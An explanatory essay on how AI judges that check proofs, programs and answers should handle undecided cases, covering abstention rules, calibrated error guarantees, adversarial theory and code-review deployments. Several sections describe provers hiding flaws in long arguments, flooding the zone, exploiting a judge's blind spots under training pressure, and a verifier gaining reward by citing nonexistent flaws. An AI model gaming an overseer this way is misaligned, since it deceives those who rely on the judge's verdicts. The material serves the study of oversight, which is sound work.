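# How an AI judge should act when it cannot tell whether a solution is flawed

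## The judge, the prover and four ways to handle an undecided case

An AI judge is a language model that decides whether a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or an exam answer, is correct. The work usually comes from another model, the prover, which gains when the judge accepts its solution, whether or not the solution is right. The judge has good grounds for a verdict on many solutions, but on others it finds no flaw and still cannot confirm that the solution is correct. Whoever runs the judge has to decide in advance how it will handle these undecided cases. It can accept the solution, reject it, pass it to a more expensive check, or report that it is unsure. The best choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on whether the prover can learn which choice is in force.

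### Why models judge other models

Machines now write solutions faster than people can read them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced one large batch on 6 October 2026, in which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 722 papers on 372 open problems. About 42% came with a complete certificate in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and people had to check the rest. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs followed within four days, though Leech and colleagues call repairs normal in frontier mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, expect that human attention, which is finite, will not keep up. Even when OpenAI ran a model on just ten research-level problems in February, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert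 review.

When a reference answer exists, the judge only has to compare the proposed answer with it. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), a small model with 8 billion parameters sees the question, the true answer and the proposed answer, and replies YES or NO; for programs, the researchers run test cases instead. Proofs are harder to check because, as *ProofVerifier* (2026) points out, a final claim can be correct while its proof is invalid, so the judge has to follow the reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) says model judges are spreading because human graders are slow and expensive. Many mathematicians also now choose to run their drafts through a model before posting, and this sometimes catches serious mistakes, according to Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026).

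The judge is often weaker than the prover because developers use their strongest model on the hard problem, while a judge that reads every attempt must be cheap to run. Trust is another reason to use a weaker judge. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a limited verifier that people trust with a more powerful prover that they do not.

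How much the gap in strength matters seems to vary with the task. *FormalJudge* (2026) tried all 16 pairings of four Qwen-2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on detecting deception. The ordinary model judges became less accurate as the model under scrutiny grew, and letting them reason at length first did not reliably help. Using a small judge reduced accuracy less on Olympiad-level proofs. Naik and colleagues averaged each judge's success on correct proofs and on flawed ones, and got 76.6% for the weakest model and 87.7% for the best. Tests on programs and other checkable tasks can also miss errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026, title shortened) looked at wrong solutions that had passed a lightweight test suite. Model readers were good at spotting those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but two frontier models reading the errors of frontier models scored only 0.59 to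 0.64, a little above chance. The paper presents this as motivation, not as a result, and two models are weak evidence of a trend.

A verdict has two main uses. It can filter which finished outputs reach a user, and it can serve as a training reward that determines which of the prover's habits grow stronger. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, make the same distinction between catching a model's falsehoods at the time of use and training it in a way that rewards honesty. One judge can do both jobs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to score proofs 1, 0.5 or 0, used those scores to reward a proof-writing model, and then used verification again to pick the best proofs. A mistake in filtering lets through one bad solution, while a mistaken reward makes the prover more likely to produce bad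 solutions of the same type.

### Two errors and two guarantees

Suppose a prover has to show that a number is not prime by submitting two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it. For 221 it submits 13 and 17, and the judge multiplies them and accepts. This judge is complete because every true claim of this kind has such a proof, so an honest prover can get it accepted. The judge is also sound because it rejects any proof of a false claim. For example, 223 is prime, so no pair that a prover submits for it will pass.

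Suppose the judge instead takes a shortcut and compares only last digits. The prover claims that 223 = 7 × 29. The true product is 203, but the judge accepts the claim because both numbers end in 3. Accepting a flawed solution is a false acceptance. (It is usually called a false positive, though Naik and colleagues call it a false negative.) If the last digits of wrong pairs were random, only 4 combinations in 100 would pass for this number. Someone testing the judge on careless mistakes would therefore report an error rate of 4%, even though a prover that has found the shortcut can get a wrong answer accepted every time.

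A judge that multiplies one-digit numbers correctly and rejects everything else makes the opposite error. It never accepts a false claim, so it is sound. But it is not complete, because it falsely rejects 13 × 17. Those are the only factors of 221 besides 1 and itself, so no honest prover can get that claim accepted.

Most practical checks allow some chance of error, and soundness then means that this chance stays small against every prover. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference schedule with J requirements. If the reviewer checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. This guarantee is weak for a long schedule, but it holds whatever the prover has written. The 77% to 88% that Naik and colleagues measured is an average over a particular set of proofs, so it doesn't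 limit how well a prover could do by searching for flaws the judge misses.

### Doubt, and errors without doubt

A search that finds no flaw does not show that a solution is correct. Proofs and Prompts published a chart that sorts preprints by the counterexamples found in them. Of 137 papers from August and September 2026, 61% were labeled "no counterexample found". A paper with that label may be correct throughout, or it may contain an error that the search missed.

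An undecided judge's output can show that something is missing, but a confidently wrong judge gives no such sign. Naik and colleagues noticed two patterns in flawed proofs that a small judge had passed. In one proof, the judge repeated an invalid combination of inequalities and approved it. In another, it invented the justification that the proof lacked and raised no objection. A rule for undecided cases does not catch these errors, because the judge never reports that it is undecided. Confident errors can also hide behind correct verdicts. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right low score while citing flaws that did not exist, so they trained a second model to check the criticisms. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain that most oversight experiments record only whether the verdict was right, and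 pay far less attention to whether the judge found the real problem.

Any policy also needs a way to detect the judge's doubt. The prompts in Naik and colleagues' study required a plain "Correct" or "Incorrect". One remedy is to ask more than once. The study had the judge grade each proof three times and measured how often all three verdicts matched. Smaller models were up to about 25% less consistent than frontier ones. A split vote is a usable sign of doubt, but a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same bad step may have persuaded the judge three times. Asking different models helps somewhat. The mathematician Najib Idrissi does this with promising arguments, and explains in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (2026) that the models' objections save time but their agreement does not establish that an argument is correct, because their errors are not independent.

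When doubt is genuine, its cause matters. Often the judge lacks a piece of knowledge, even though nobody is trying to confuse it. For example, one 62-page proof in OpenAI's October release concerns whether any algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that it depends on two other new results from the same release, which were still unconfirmed when they wrote. A judge could follow the whole proof without finding a mistake and still have no basis for accepting the theorem. More knowledge resolves this kind of doubt, and a stronger judge may have it. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, a checking model did better the further its ability exceeded that of the model it checked (a correlation of 0.63). On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the correlation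 was only 0.12, and a model of equal size from another family worked as well as a much stronger one.

A prover can also create doubt on purpose. It can bury the weak step in forty pages of routine algebra, or rely on a result that the judge cannot look up. Anil and colleagues found that if the prover has to fix its strategy first, its best move is to tell the verifier nothing useful, which they call flooding the zone. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which milder versions worked on people. One adviser argued to a less informed human judge, and many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

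Doubt from an honest gap in knowledge and doubt that a prover creates deliberately can look identical to the judge. In both cases, it may see a long argument with no visible flaw and a step it cannot confirm. A policy therefore generally cannot treat the two differently, so one that suits honest gaps will also apply to deliberately created doubt, and a prover with something to gain will create more of it.

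### Four policies and a thousand solutions

Under **default acceptance**, the judge accepts every undecided case, and under **default rejection**, it rejects every one. Under **escalation**, it gives no verdict and passes the case to a check that uses more resources, such as a longer examination, a stronger model, a debate between two models or a human expert. Under the fourth policy, the judge issues an **uncertainty report**, which states how sure the judge is or what it could not check.

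In an invented example, a prover submits 1,000 solutions, of which 600 are correct and 400 flawed. The judge correctly clears 400 and correctly finds flaws in 300. It is undecided on the remaining 300, of which 200 are correct and 100 flawed. Real judges also make confident errors, but the example leaves them out so that every difference in the results comes from the policy.

| Policy for the 300 undecided cases | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | What it costs |
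|---|---|---|---|
| Default acceptance | 600 | 100 | 100 false acceptances |
| Default rejection | 400 | 0 | 200 false rejections |
| Escalation | 400, plus those the review accepts | None before the review | 300 reviews |
| Uncertainty report | 400, plus those the reader accepts | Depends on the reader | 300 reports to act on |

Default acceptance makes half as many mistakes as default rejection, but one in seven of the solutions it accepts is flawed. Default rejection accepts no flawed solutions but rejects a third of the correct ones. On these numbers, default rejection is better if a false acceptance does more than twice the damage of a false rejection. The ratio is surely higher than two for a program that controls a hospital pump, but it may well be lower for a list of promising ideas that a researcher will read anyway.

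The last two rows of the table stay open because escalation and reporting end the judge's part without deciding the case. Escalation needs a reviewer, a budget and a rule for when the reviewer cannot tell either. With 300 undecided cases and time for 50 reviews, 250 solutions still need some default. To label training data, Shao and colleagues run many analyses of each proof. They accept the proof if no analysis finds a legitimate flaw, give it the lowest score if enough confirmed analyses agree on that score, and otherwise discard it or send it to human experts. Discarding a proof works for training data, where another will do, but not for a user who needs an answer to a particular question. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, a claim fails if the reviewer uses up its allotted questions before the evidence reaches a fixed threshold.

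The effect of an uncertainty report depends on how the reader uses it. Suppose the judge cannot tell the 300 undecided solutions apart and correctly gives each a two-in-three chance of being right. A reader who accepts anything above 50% will accept all 300, including the 100 flawed ones, just as default acceptance would. A reader who requires 90% will reject all 300, including the 200 correct ones, just as default rejection would. The judge has reported honestly in both cases, but has left the decision to someone who may know less about the solution.

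### When the prover learns the policy

So far the 1,000 solutions have stayed fixed while the policy changed, but in practice the prover may respond to the policy. This creates a game in which the judge commits to a policy, the prover learns it, and the prover submits whatever does best under it. Committing means that the judge applies the same rule to every solution, however persuasive. This order has a theoretical advantage, since Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier moves first, before either side sees the problem, the game settles on a sound and complete protocol if one is available to the verifier.

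If the prover's reward depends on the judge's verdicts, training strengthens whatever the judge lets through, even if the prover never reads the policy or intends to deceive anyone. Search alone can have a similar effect. For their hardest problems, Shao and colleagues kept a pool of candidate proofs and had their model revise them for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 verification attempts. This procedure selects for correct proofs, but also for any flawed proofs whose errors the verifier tends to miss. In their case, most of the selected proofs seem to have been correct, since human experts who examined the top-scoring proofs credited the system with five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

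Accuracy on existing solutions is therefore a poor guide to how a policy will hold up. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that believes whatever it is told. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which answer to argue for on a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. This judge would therefore also score over 90%, while providing no oversight. Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the prover's incentive instead, by comparing the reward it gets for arguing for the true answer with the reward it gets for arguing for a false one.

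Of the thousand solutions, default acceptance lets through every correct one and 25% of the flawed ones (100 of 400). Default rejection lets through 67% of the correct ones and none of the flawed ones. Both policies therefore reward the prover for being correct. But nobody designed these flaws to escape notice, and under default acceptance a prover can raise the 25% without solving any more problems, by rewriting solutions to hide flaws that the judge would otherwise have found. Under default rejection, the same rewriting doesn't help the prover, which has to make correct solutions easier to confirm or find a flawed one that the judge will confidently clear.

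## Abstaining when confidence is too low

A judge that may withhold its verdict needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule comes from Chi-Keung Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters. It compares the penalties for a correct verdict, a wrong verdict and an abstention. The rule works well as long as the judge's confidence is as reliable as it was when last measured. A prover can make that confidence unreliable by tailoring its submissions to the judge. Some guarantees still hold in that case, but they apply to much simpler problems than judging a long proof.

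### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that a solution is correct, given everything the judge can see in it. A false acceptance has a loss of *A*, a false rejection has a loss of *R*, and a correct verdict has no loss. Abstaining has a loss of *c* whether or not the solution is correct. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*)*A* for accepting and *pR* for rejecting. Under Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states for general losses, the judge chooses the verdict with the lower expected loss, but abstains if that loss exceeds *c*.

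If the judge has to give a verdict, accepting has a lower expected loss than rejecting when (1 − *p*)*A* < *pR*, or equivalently when *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*). If a false acceptance does nine times the damage of a false rejection (*A* = 9, *R* = 1), the judge should accept only when *p* is above 0.9. At that threshold, both verdicts have an expected loss of *AR*/(*A* + *R*), which in this example is also 0.9. This is the highest expected loss for a judge that always picks the better verdict, because on either side of the threshold one of the verdicts has a lower expected loss. Abstaining is therefore useful only if its loss, *c*, is below *AR*/(*A* + *R*). When both errors have a loss of 1, the limit is 0.5, the same as the expected loss from tossing a coin.

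When *c* is below the limit, the judge uses two thresholds instead of one. Accepting beats abstaining when (1 − *p*)*A* < *c*, or *p* > 1 − *c*/*A*. Rejecting beats abstaining when *p* < *c*/*R*. With *c* = 0.3, the judge accepts above about 0.967, rejects below 0.3 and abstains in between. Without the option to abstain, it would reject everything below 0.9, which covers most of that middle range. With these values, abstaining therefore mainly saves correct solutions from rejection, and it keeps out flawed ones only when *p* is between 0.9 and 0.967.

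The 300 undecided solutions in the earlier example each had a two-in-three chance of being correct. Accepting them all would now give a total loss of 900 (100 flawed solutions at 9 each), compared with 200 for rejecting them and 90 for abstaining. If *c* were 0.7, abstaining would give a loss of 210, and rejection would be slightly better. The best choice therefore depends on *c*, which represents the consequences of abstaining, such as a delay or an hour of an expert's time. Methods for learning to defer also account for the chance that the expert is wrong, which a fixed *c* leaves out.

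### Coverage and selective risk

It can be hard to weigh the harm of a wrong verdict against the burden of abstaining, especially when the harm is a wrong diagnosis and the burden is staff time. An operator can instead set a target error rate. Selective classification pairs a classifier with a second function that selects the cases on which to use it. Coverage is the share of cases on which the pair gives a verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts.

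Suppose a judge is 98% sure of its verdict on 50 solutions, 90% sure on 30 and 60% sure on 20, and that these figures are accurate. If it gives only the first 50 verdicts, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 2%. If it also gives the next 30, coverage rises to 80%, but the expected number of errors rises from one to four, so selective risk rises to 5%. If it gives all 100 verdicts, selective risk is 12%.

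An operator might set the largest acceptable risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize risk. Franc and colleagues proved that both goals lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's costs. The judge ranks its verdicts by expected cost, gives those below a cutoff, and abstains on the rest. It may choose at random for cases exactly at the cutoff. The ranking therefore matters more than the stated confidence, and no cutoff can fix a judge that is most confident when it is wrong. Reporting 99% instead of 80% does no harm if the judge still ranks its verdicts correctly, because someone can find the right cutoff from data.

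A plain error rate also doesn't show which kind of error the judge makes. Suppose it gives 1,000 verdicts, 800 rejections and 200 acceptances, and 10% of the verdicts are wrong. If all 100 errors are false acceptances, half of the accepted solutions are flawed. Selective risk, as defined in Franc and colleagues' paper, can weight errors differently, and an operator worried about false acceptances would need to give those errors more weight.

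### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, calibrate such a cutoff for models that judge factual answers. The judge sees a question and another model's answer, but no reference answer, and outputs True or False. Its uncertainty score is the entropy of the probabilities it gives to those two words. The entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal and falls to zero as one of them approaches 1.

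The researchers took 2,000 questions from each of four question-answering benchmarks and used the reference answers to label every verdict right or wrong. They split the questions randomly into equal calibration and test sets, and repeated this 100 times. For each candidate threshold, they counted the calibration verdicts that fell below it and the errors among them. Because the observed error rate may be low by luck, they replaced it with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. At a confidence level of 95%, this bound is the true error rate at which 5% of samples would have that few errors or fewer. For example, 20 errors in 200 verdicts is an observed rate of 10%, but the bound is about 14%. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of 5% takes at least 59 verdicts.

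Among the thresholds whose bound is at or below the target, the method then chooses the one with the most coverage. If the threshold was fixed in advance and its bound meets the target, the operator can be 95% confident that the judge's long-run error rate is no higher than the target. Earlier work, such as *Trust or Escalate*, gave a similar guarantee for judges that predict which of two responses people prefer.

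Badshah and colleagues add a second threshold so that the judge can look up information before abstaining. The judge first relies on its own knowledge and gives its verdict if its uncertainty is below the first threshold. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks again. The judge gives its new verdict if the new uncertainty is below the second threshold and abstains if it is not. The guarantee still holds for any fixed pair of thresholds, because the route each case takes then depends only on that case, and the errors among the released verdicts still behave like independent draws with one error rate.

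Across two answering models, four judges and four benchmarks, the average error rate never exceeded the target, but coverage varied widely. The table shows Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, judging its own answers on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Target error rate | Measured error rate with search | Coverage without search | Coverage with search | Coverage with search, corrected for trying many thresholds |
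|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 15% | 13% | 1% | 49% | 0% |
| 20% | 18% | 5% | 74% | 30% |
| 25% | 23% | 17% | 96% | 72% |

The coverage in the bottom row is high because the target is easy to meet. With search, this judge is right on 76% of the questions when it has to answer them all, so it can meet a target of 25% while abstaining on almost nothing. At a target of 5%, no judge on any benchmark gave verdicts on more than 21% of cases, and most gave almost none. The task was also harder when a stronger model wrote the answers. At a target of 20% on HotpotQA, the best coverage was 86% for answers from Qwen3-8B and 53% for answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

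The paper attributes the gain from searching to the retrieved evidence, but part of it seems to come from the prompt. The search prompt with an empty evidence slot raised coverage on HotpotQA at the 20% target from 5% to 57%, compared with 74% when the evidence was included. Asking the judge whether its first verdict was right raised coverage to only 7%. Searching also made the judge less confident on 14% to 29% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

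The last column of the table accounts for how many pairs of uncertainty values the method tests. It tries every pair of observed values, which can mean a million pairs for 1,000 calibration questions. Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so with that many pairs, some will probably pass by luck. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing that 5% chance by the number of pairs. With a million pairs, certifying a 5% error rate then takes 328 verdicts without a mistake, up from 59. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the correction cuts this judge's coverage at the 20% target from 82% to 5%.

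Badshah and colleagues consider the correction far too strict, because neighboring thresholds select nearly the same cases, and they use uncorrected thresholds for their main results. The measured error rates suggest that this did little harm, but the 95% guarantee does not strictly cover those thresholds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the risk of a threshold chosen from calibration data as a separate statistical question. *SIFT* (2026), a method for checking written chains of reasoning that can also abstain, chooses its threshold from a finite list fixed in advance. A list of 20 would reduce the requirement from 328 flawless verdicts to 117.

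This mathematics doesn't depend on a solution's length, so the method would work for proofs too. The labels would be the main expense, since an expert would have to grade every research-level proof in the calibration set.

### The premise that a prover can break

The guarantee assumes that calibration cases and future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) points out that the usual methods of this kind need at least exchangeability. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely, so future cases do not differ systematically from calibration cases.

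Some accidental drift seems harmless. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later and got substantially different pages. The old thresholds still kept error rates below their targets, and coverage changed by no more than six percentage points. But they warn that any change to the task, the judge or the model that writes the answers requires a new calibration. A prover in training is a new model after every update, so recalibrating each time would take a constant supply of freshly labeled solutions.

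The same problem affects Chow's rule, because *p* depends on where a solution comes from as well as what it looks like. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 solutions the same confidence score, and 970 of them are correct. Then *p* is 0.97, just above the threshold of 0.967, so the judge should accept them. If a prover then learns to write flawed solutions that receive this score and submits 70 of them, *p* falls to 970/1,070, or about 0.91. Each acceptance now has an expected loss of 0.84, nearly three times the loss from abstaining. The judge should now abstain on the whole group, but it continues to accept them because no solution looks different from before.

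A prover that submits only solutions the judge confidently misjudges can push the error rate toward 100% without causing any more abstentions.

### A guarantee for arbitrary cases

In 2020, a group of theorists showed that abstention can still give a guarantee when an adversary chooses the cases, provided that the learner sees many of them together. The setting of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, has three steps:

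1. The learner receives *n* labeled examples from an ordinary distribution and fits a classifier to them.
2. Nature draws *n* new cases from the same distribution. An adversary who knows the classifier, the true answers and the learner's algorithm replaces as many of them as it likes with anything at all.
3. The learner sees the resulting batch without labels and decides on which cases to abstain.

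The guarantee requires the true answers to follow a rule from a known class. It depends on the class's VC dimension *d*, the size of the largest set of cases that rules in the class can label in every possible way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the learner is wrong on at most a share ε of the altered batch and would abstain on at most a share ε of the original one. Here ε is roughly √(2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*), where *n* is both the number of labeled examples and the number of cases in the batch. If *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, ε is about 6%.

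The Rejectron algorithm looks for rivals to the classifier, which are other rules from the class that agree with it on all the labeled examples but disagree with it on many cases in the batch. The algorithm abstains wherever the classifier and a rival disagree, then looks for another rival among the remaining cases, and stops when no rival disagrees on more than a share ε of the batch. The true rule agrees with all the labeled examples, so if the classifier were wrong on remaining cases that made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would be a rival and the algorithm would not have stopped. No labeled example falls where a rival disagrees with the classifier, so few new cases from the same distribution will fall there, and the algorithm will rarely abstain on them.

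The learner needs to see the batch because an adversary who has found one mistake can repeat it in many copies that look normal individually and are suspicious only as a cluster. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this attack on handwritten letters. Their adversary found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each image, changing a single pixel slightly in every copy. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that classifies each image separately, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 77% on the adversarial set. A simple version of the batch method, which trains a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, kept both errors and needless abstentions low.

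The drawback is that the learner may abstain on any number of the altered cases. The share of the batch on which it abstains is at most ε plus the share that the adversary changed. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, analyze this in Chow's terms, with a penalty of 1 for an error and a fixed penalty for an abstention. They show that the average loss is at most the abstention penalty times the share of altered cases, plus a small term for learning. With an abstention penalty of 0.3 and 10% of cases altered, the bound is 0.03 plus that term. The learner does about as well as if it had been told which cases were altered and had abstained on exactly those.

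Noise weakens the guarantee. If even the best rule in the class is wrong 2% of the time, no learner can guarantee that both errors and needless abstentions stay below 5%. This matters for judges that learn from human grades, because graders make mistakes and disagree.

### From simple classifiers to judges of proofs

The assumption that the right answer stays the same between training and use suits proofs well, because a proof's validity does not change over time. The other assumptions fit badly. The VC dimension of neural networks, including language models, grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so for an 8-billion-parameter judge, the formula would require trillions of labeled solutions to give a useful bound.

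Rejectron can also require too much computation. It repeatedly has to find the rule in its class that makes the fewest errors on a set of examples, which is intractable even for some very simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gives the first efficient algorithms, which assume that the labeled examples follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends this to richer classes, including short logical formulas over random bits. The rules that separate valid proofs from invalid ones are far more complicated than the rules in any of these classes.

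A judge also often has to decide on solutions one at a time, without a batch to compare them with. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) points out that past submissions may then be contaminated too. In *Tight Mistake–Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) study a stream of ordinary cases into which an adversary inserts as many of its own as it likes. They count every mistake, but count abstentions only on ordinary cases. If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, it makes at most about 48*d* mistakes in a million cases, with two needless abstentions on average. If it doesn't, balancing mistakes against needless abstentions gives on the order of √(*dT*) of each in *T* cases, or roughly 3,000 of each for *d* = 10 and a million cases. For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more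 than a constant factor.

The second result requires the adversary to choose all its cases in advance. A prover in training instead reacts to the learner's decisions, and Blanchard and colleagues have comparable bounds against that kind of adversary only for classes with additional structure. Their learner is also told the right answer, at least after each verdict it gives. A judge of hard proofs usually has no such feedback, since there would be little need for the judge if someone could always supply the right answer.

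*Learning When to Stop* (2026) generalizes Rejectron from single predictions to whole sequences of actions, for a system that learns by imitation. A proof is also a sequence of steps, but an imitation learner has examples of what to do at each step, whereas a judge needs to know whether an unfamiliar step is valid.

The practice of examining submissions together does carry over to proofs, and it suits training, where a prover already submits solutions in large batches. If 40 of 200 proofs suddenly rely on the same unconfirmed lemma, the repetition is a warning sign that the judge would miss by reading each proof alone. An operator could also train a simple classifier to separate current solutions from those in the calibration set, and have the judge abstain on the ones the classifier easily identifies as new. Neither check has a guarantee for proofs. Both will also hold up correct solutions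 when an honest prover finds a new technique, which will most affect a prover that is better than those used for calibration.

### Why noticing manipulation is hard

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, for small alterations, there is a limit on how much easier it is for a judge to notice that something is wrong with an input than to judge it correctly. An attacker takes an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and changes it by at most a distance *e*. A detector is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust on an input if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within distance *e*, either gives the correct label or abstains.

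Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never abstains and is robust up to distance *e*/2:

1. Run the detector on the altered input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within *e*/2 of the altered one for any that the detector does label, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original is within *e*/2 of the altered input and the detector labels it. Any input the search finds is within *e*/2 of the altered input, and so within *e* of the original. The detector never gives a wrong label within that distance, so the label the search returns is correct. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at *e*/2 yields a detector robust at *e*. Leaving computing time aside, the option to abstain therefore only doubles the distance a defense can handle. The search is far too slow for images, but it needs no additional training data,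 and Tramèr argues that a lack of data has held back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power.

He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any that researchers had built. One detector for small color images reportedly handled 75% of images at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier that handles 75% at half that distance, 1.45. The best known classifier managed 30% there. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against attacks that did not adapt to the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. By contrast, the theorem fits the results for defenses with mathematically proven robustness. One such detector reached 37% at twice the distance at which a proven classifier reached 39%.

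A detector can also look good because Tramèr's definition doesn't penalize abstaining on altered inputs. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) examined a method that abstained on fewer than 2% of unaltered images of digits, but for 99.3% of the images, some alteration a twentieth of the permitted size made it abstain. A judge like this would be easy to overload with undecided cases, since trivial edits could make it abstain on almost any correct solution. Chen and colleagues show that abstaining near the classifier's decision boundary can still reduce the total loss if abstentions are penalized less on heavily altered inputs than on slightly altered ones.

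Tramèr's theorem assumes that small changes leave the right answer the same, so it does not apply to arbitrary edits of a proof, where changing one sign can make a valid proof invalid. But it holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so one could measure distance in reversible rewrites that never affect correctness, such as renaming a variable or reordering independent steps. Suppose a judge correctly rejects a flawed proof, and either rejects or abstains on every version within ten such rewrites. Then, for any version within five rewrites of the original, searching all the versions within five rewrites of that version would always find the right verdict. With 50 possible rewrites at each step, the search could involve about 300 million versions. A judge that always abstains safely on disguised flaws must therefore have enough information to recognize flaws under milder disguises,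 so claims of reliable abstention under rewriting deserve the same suspicion as the 12 detectors. The theorem does not cover a flawed proof that the judge cannot reject in any form, because the argument starts from a version that the judge gets right.

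## Accepting when no flaw is found

Default acceptance is the usual policy in everyday software work, where a change goes ahead unless a reviewer objects. It avoids delaying correct work and is often the most efficient policy when most undecided cases are correct and mistakes are easy to undo. It works badly when a prover learns to hide flaws in its solutions or can keep submitting until a flawed one is accepted. Many AI judges also tend to accept solutions without being told to, so an operator may be running this policy without having chosen it.

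### The cost of false alarms

Suppose 950 of 1,000 code changes are correct, and a reviewer objects to 80% of the flawed ones and 10% of the correct ones. It raises 40 justified objections and 95 false alarms. Programmers who learn that seven in ten objections are baseless will probably stop reading them, and so miss the 40 justified ones.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI designed its Codex code reviewer to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a defense that is slow or noisy. By the paper's formula, a comment is worth making if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. For example, if catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking takes 10 and a false alarm wastes another 20, the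 reviewer should comment only when it is more than 37.5% sure. Below that it should stay silent, even if it has some suspicion. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's own coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code.

The internet company Cloudflare goes further and lets its AI reviewer approve changes. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), its first attempt gave a model the changed lines and asked for bugs, which produced many vague suggestions and reports of syntax errors that didn't exist. The current system runs up to seven specialized reviewers, with instructions that list what not to flag, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A coordinating model then drops speculative findings and decides whether to approve the change, with a bias that Cloudflare describes as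 "explicitly toward approval". It still approves a change that has one warning, but withdraws approval if several warnings suggest a pattern of risk, and blocks the change if it finds a critical problem or a danger to production.

Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, this system reviewed 48,095 changes, many of them more than once. It produced about 1.2 findings per review, at an average cost of $1.19. Engineers can force an approval by writing "break glass", and did so on 0.6% of changes. That low rate shows that the reviewer rarely obstructed engineers, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer approved. Cloudflare says the system does not replace human review, and that it struggles with subtle timing bugs and with effects on other systems. Trębacz and colleagues do report that fewer changes at OpenAI now need a bug fix after they are merged.

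A strict judge can also reduce the number of problems solved. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyzed an agent that repairs real software issues. With one attempt per issue, the agent fixed 32.5% of the issues when the system submitted every repair, but 25.1% when a model judge first screened out repairs it scored below 0.5. The rate fell because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Counting only fixed issues treats a wrong repair as no worse than no repair, which favors accepting by default.

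### Judges that lean toward acceptance

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write comments to help high-school students fix 366 of their faulty Python programs. All 14 models then judged each comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most judges recognized more than 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a pattern that Jain and colleagues call agreeableness bias.

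This bias hardly shows in overall accuracy. A judge with those two rates would be right about 91% of the time, while a judge that approved everything without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of invalid comments, the highest rate, but recognized 83.8% of valid ones, the lowest rate.

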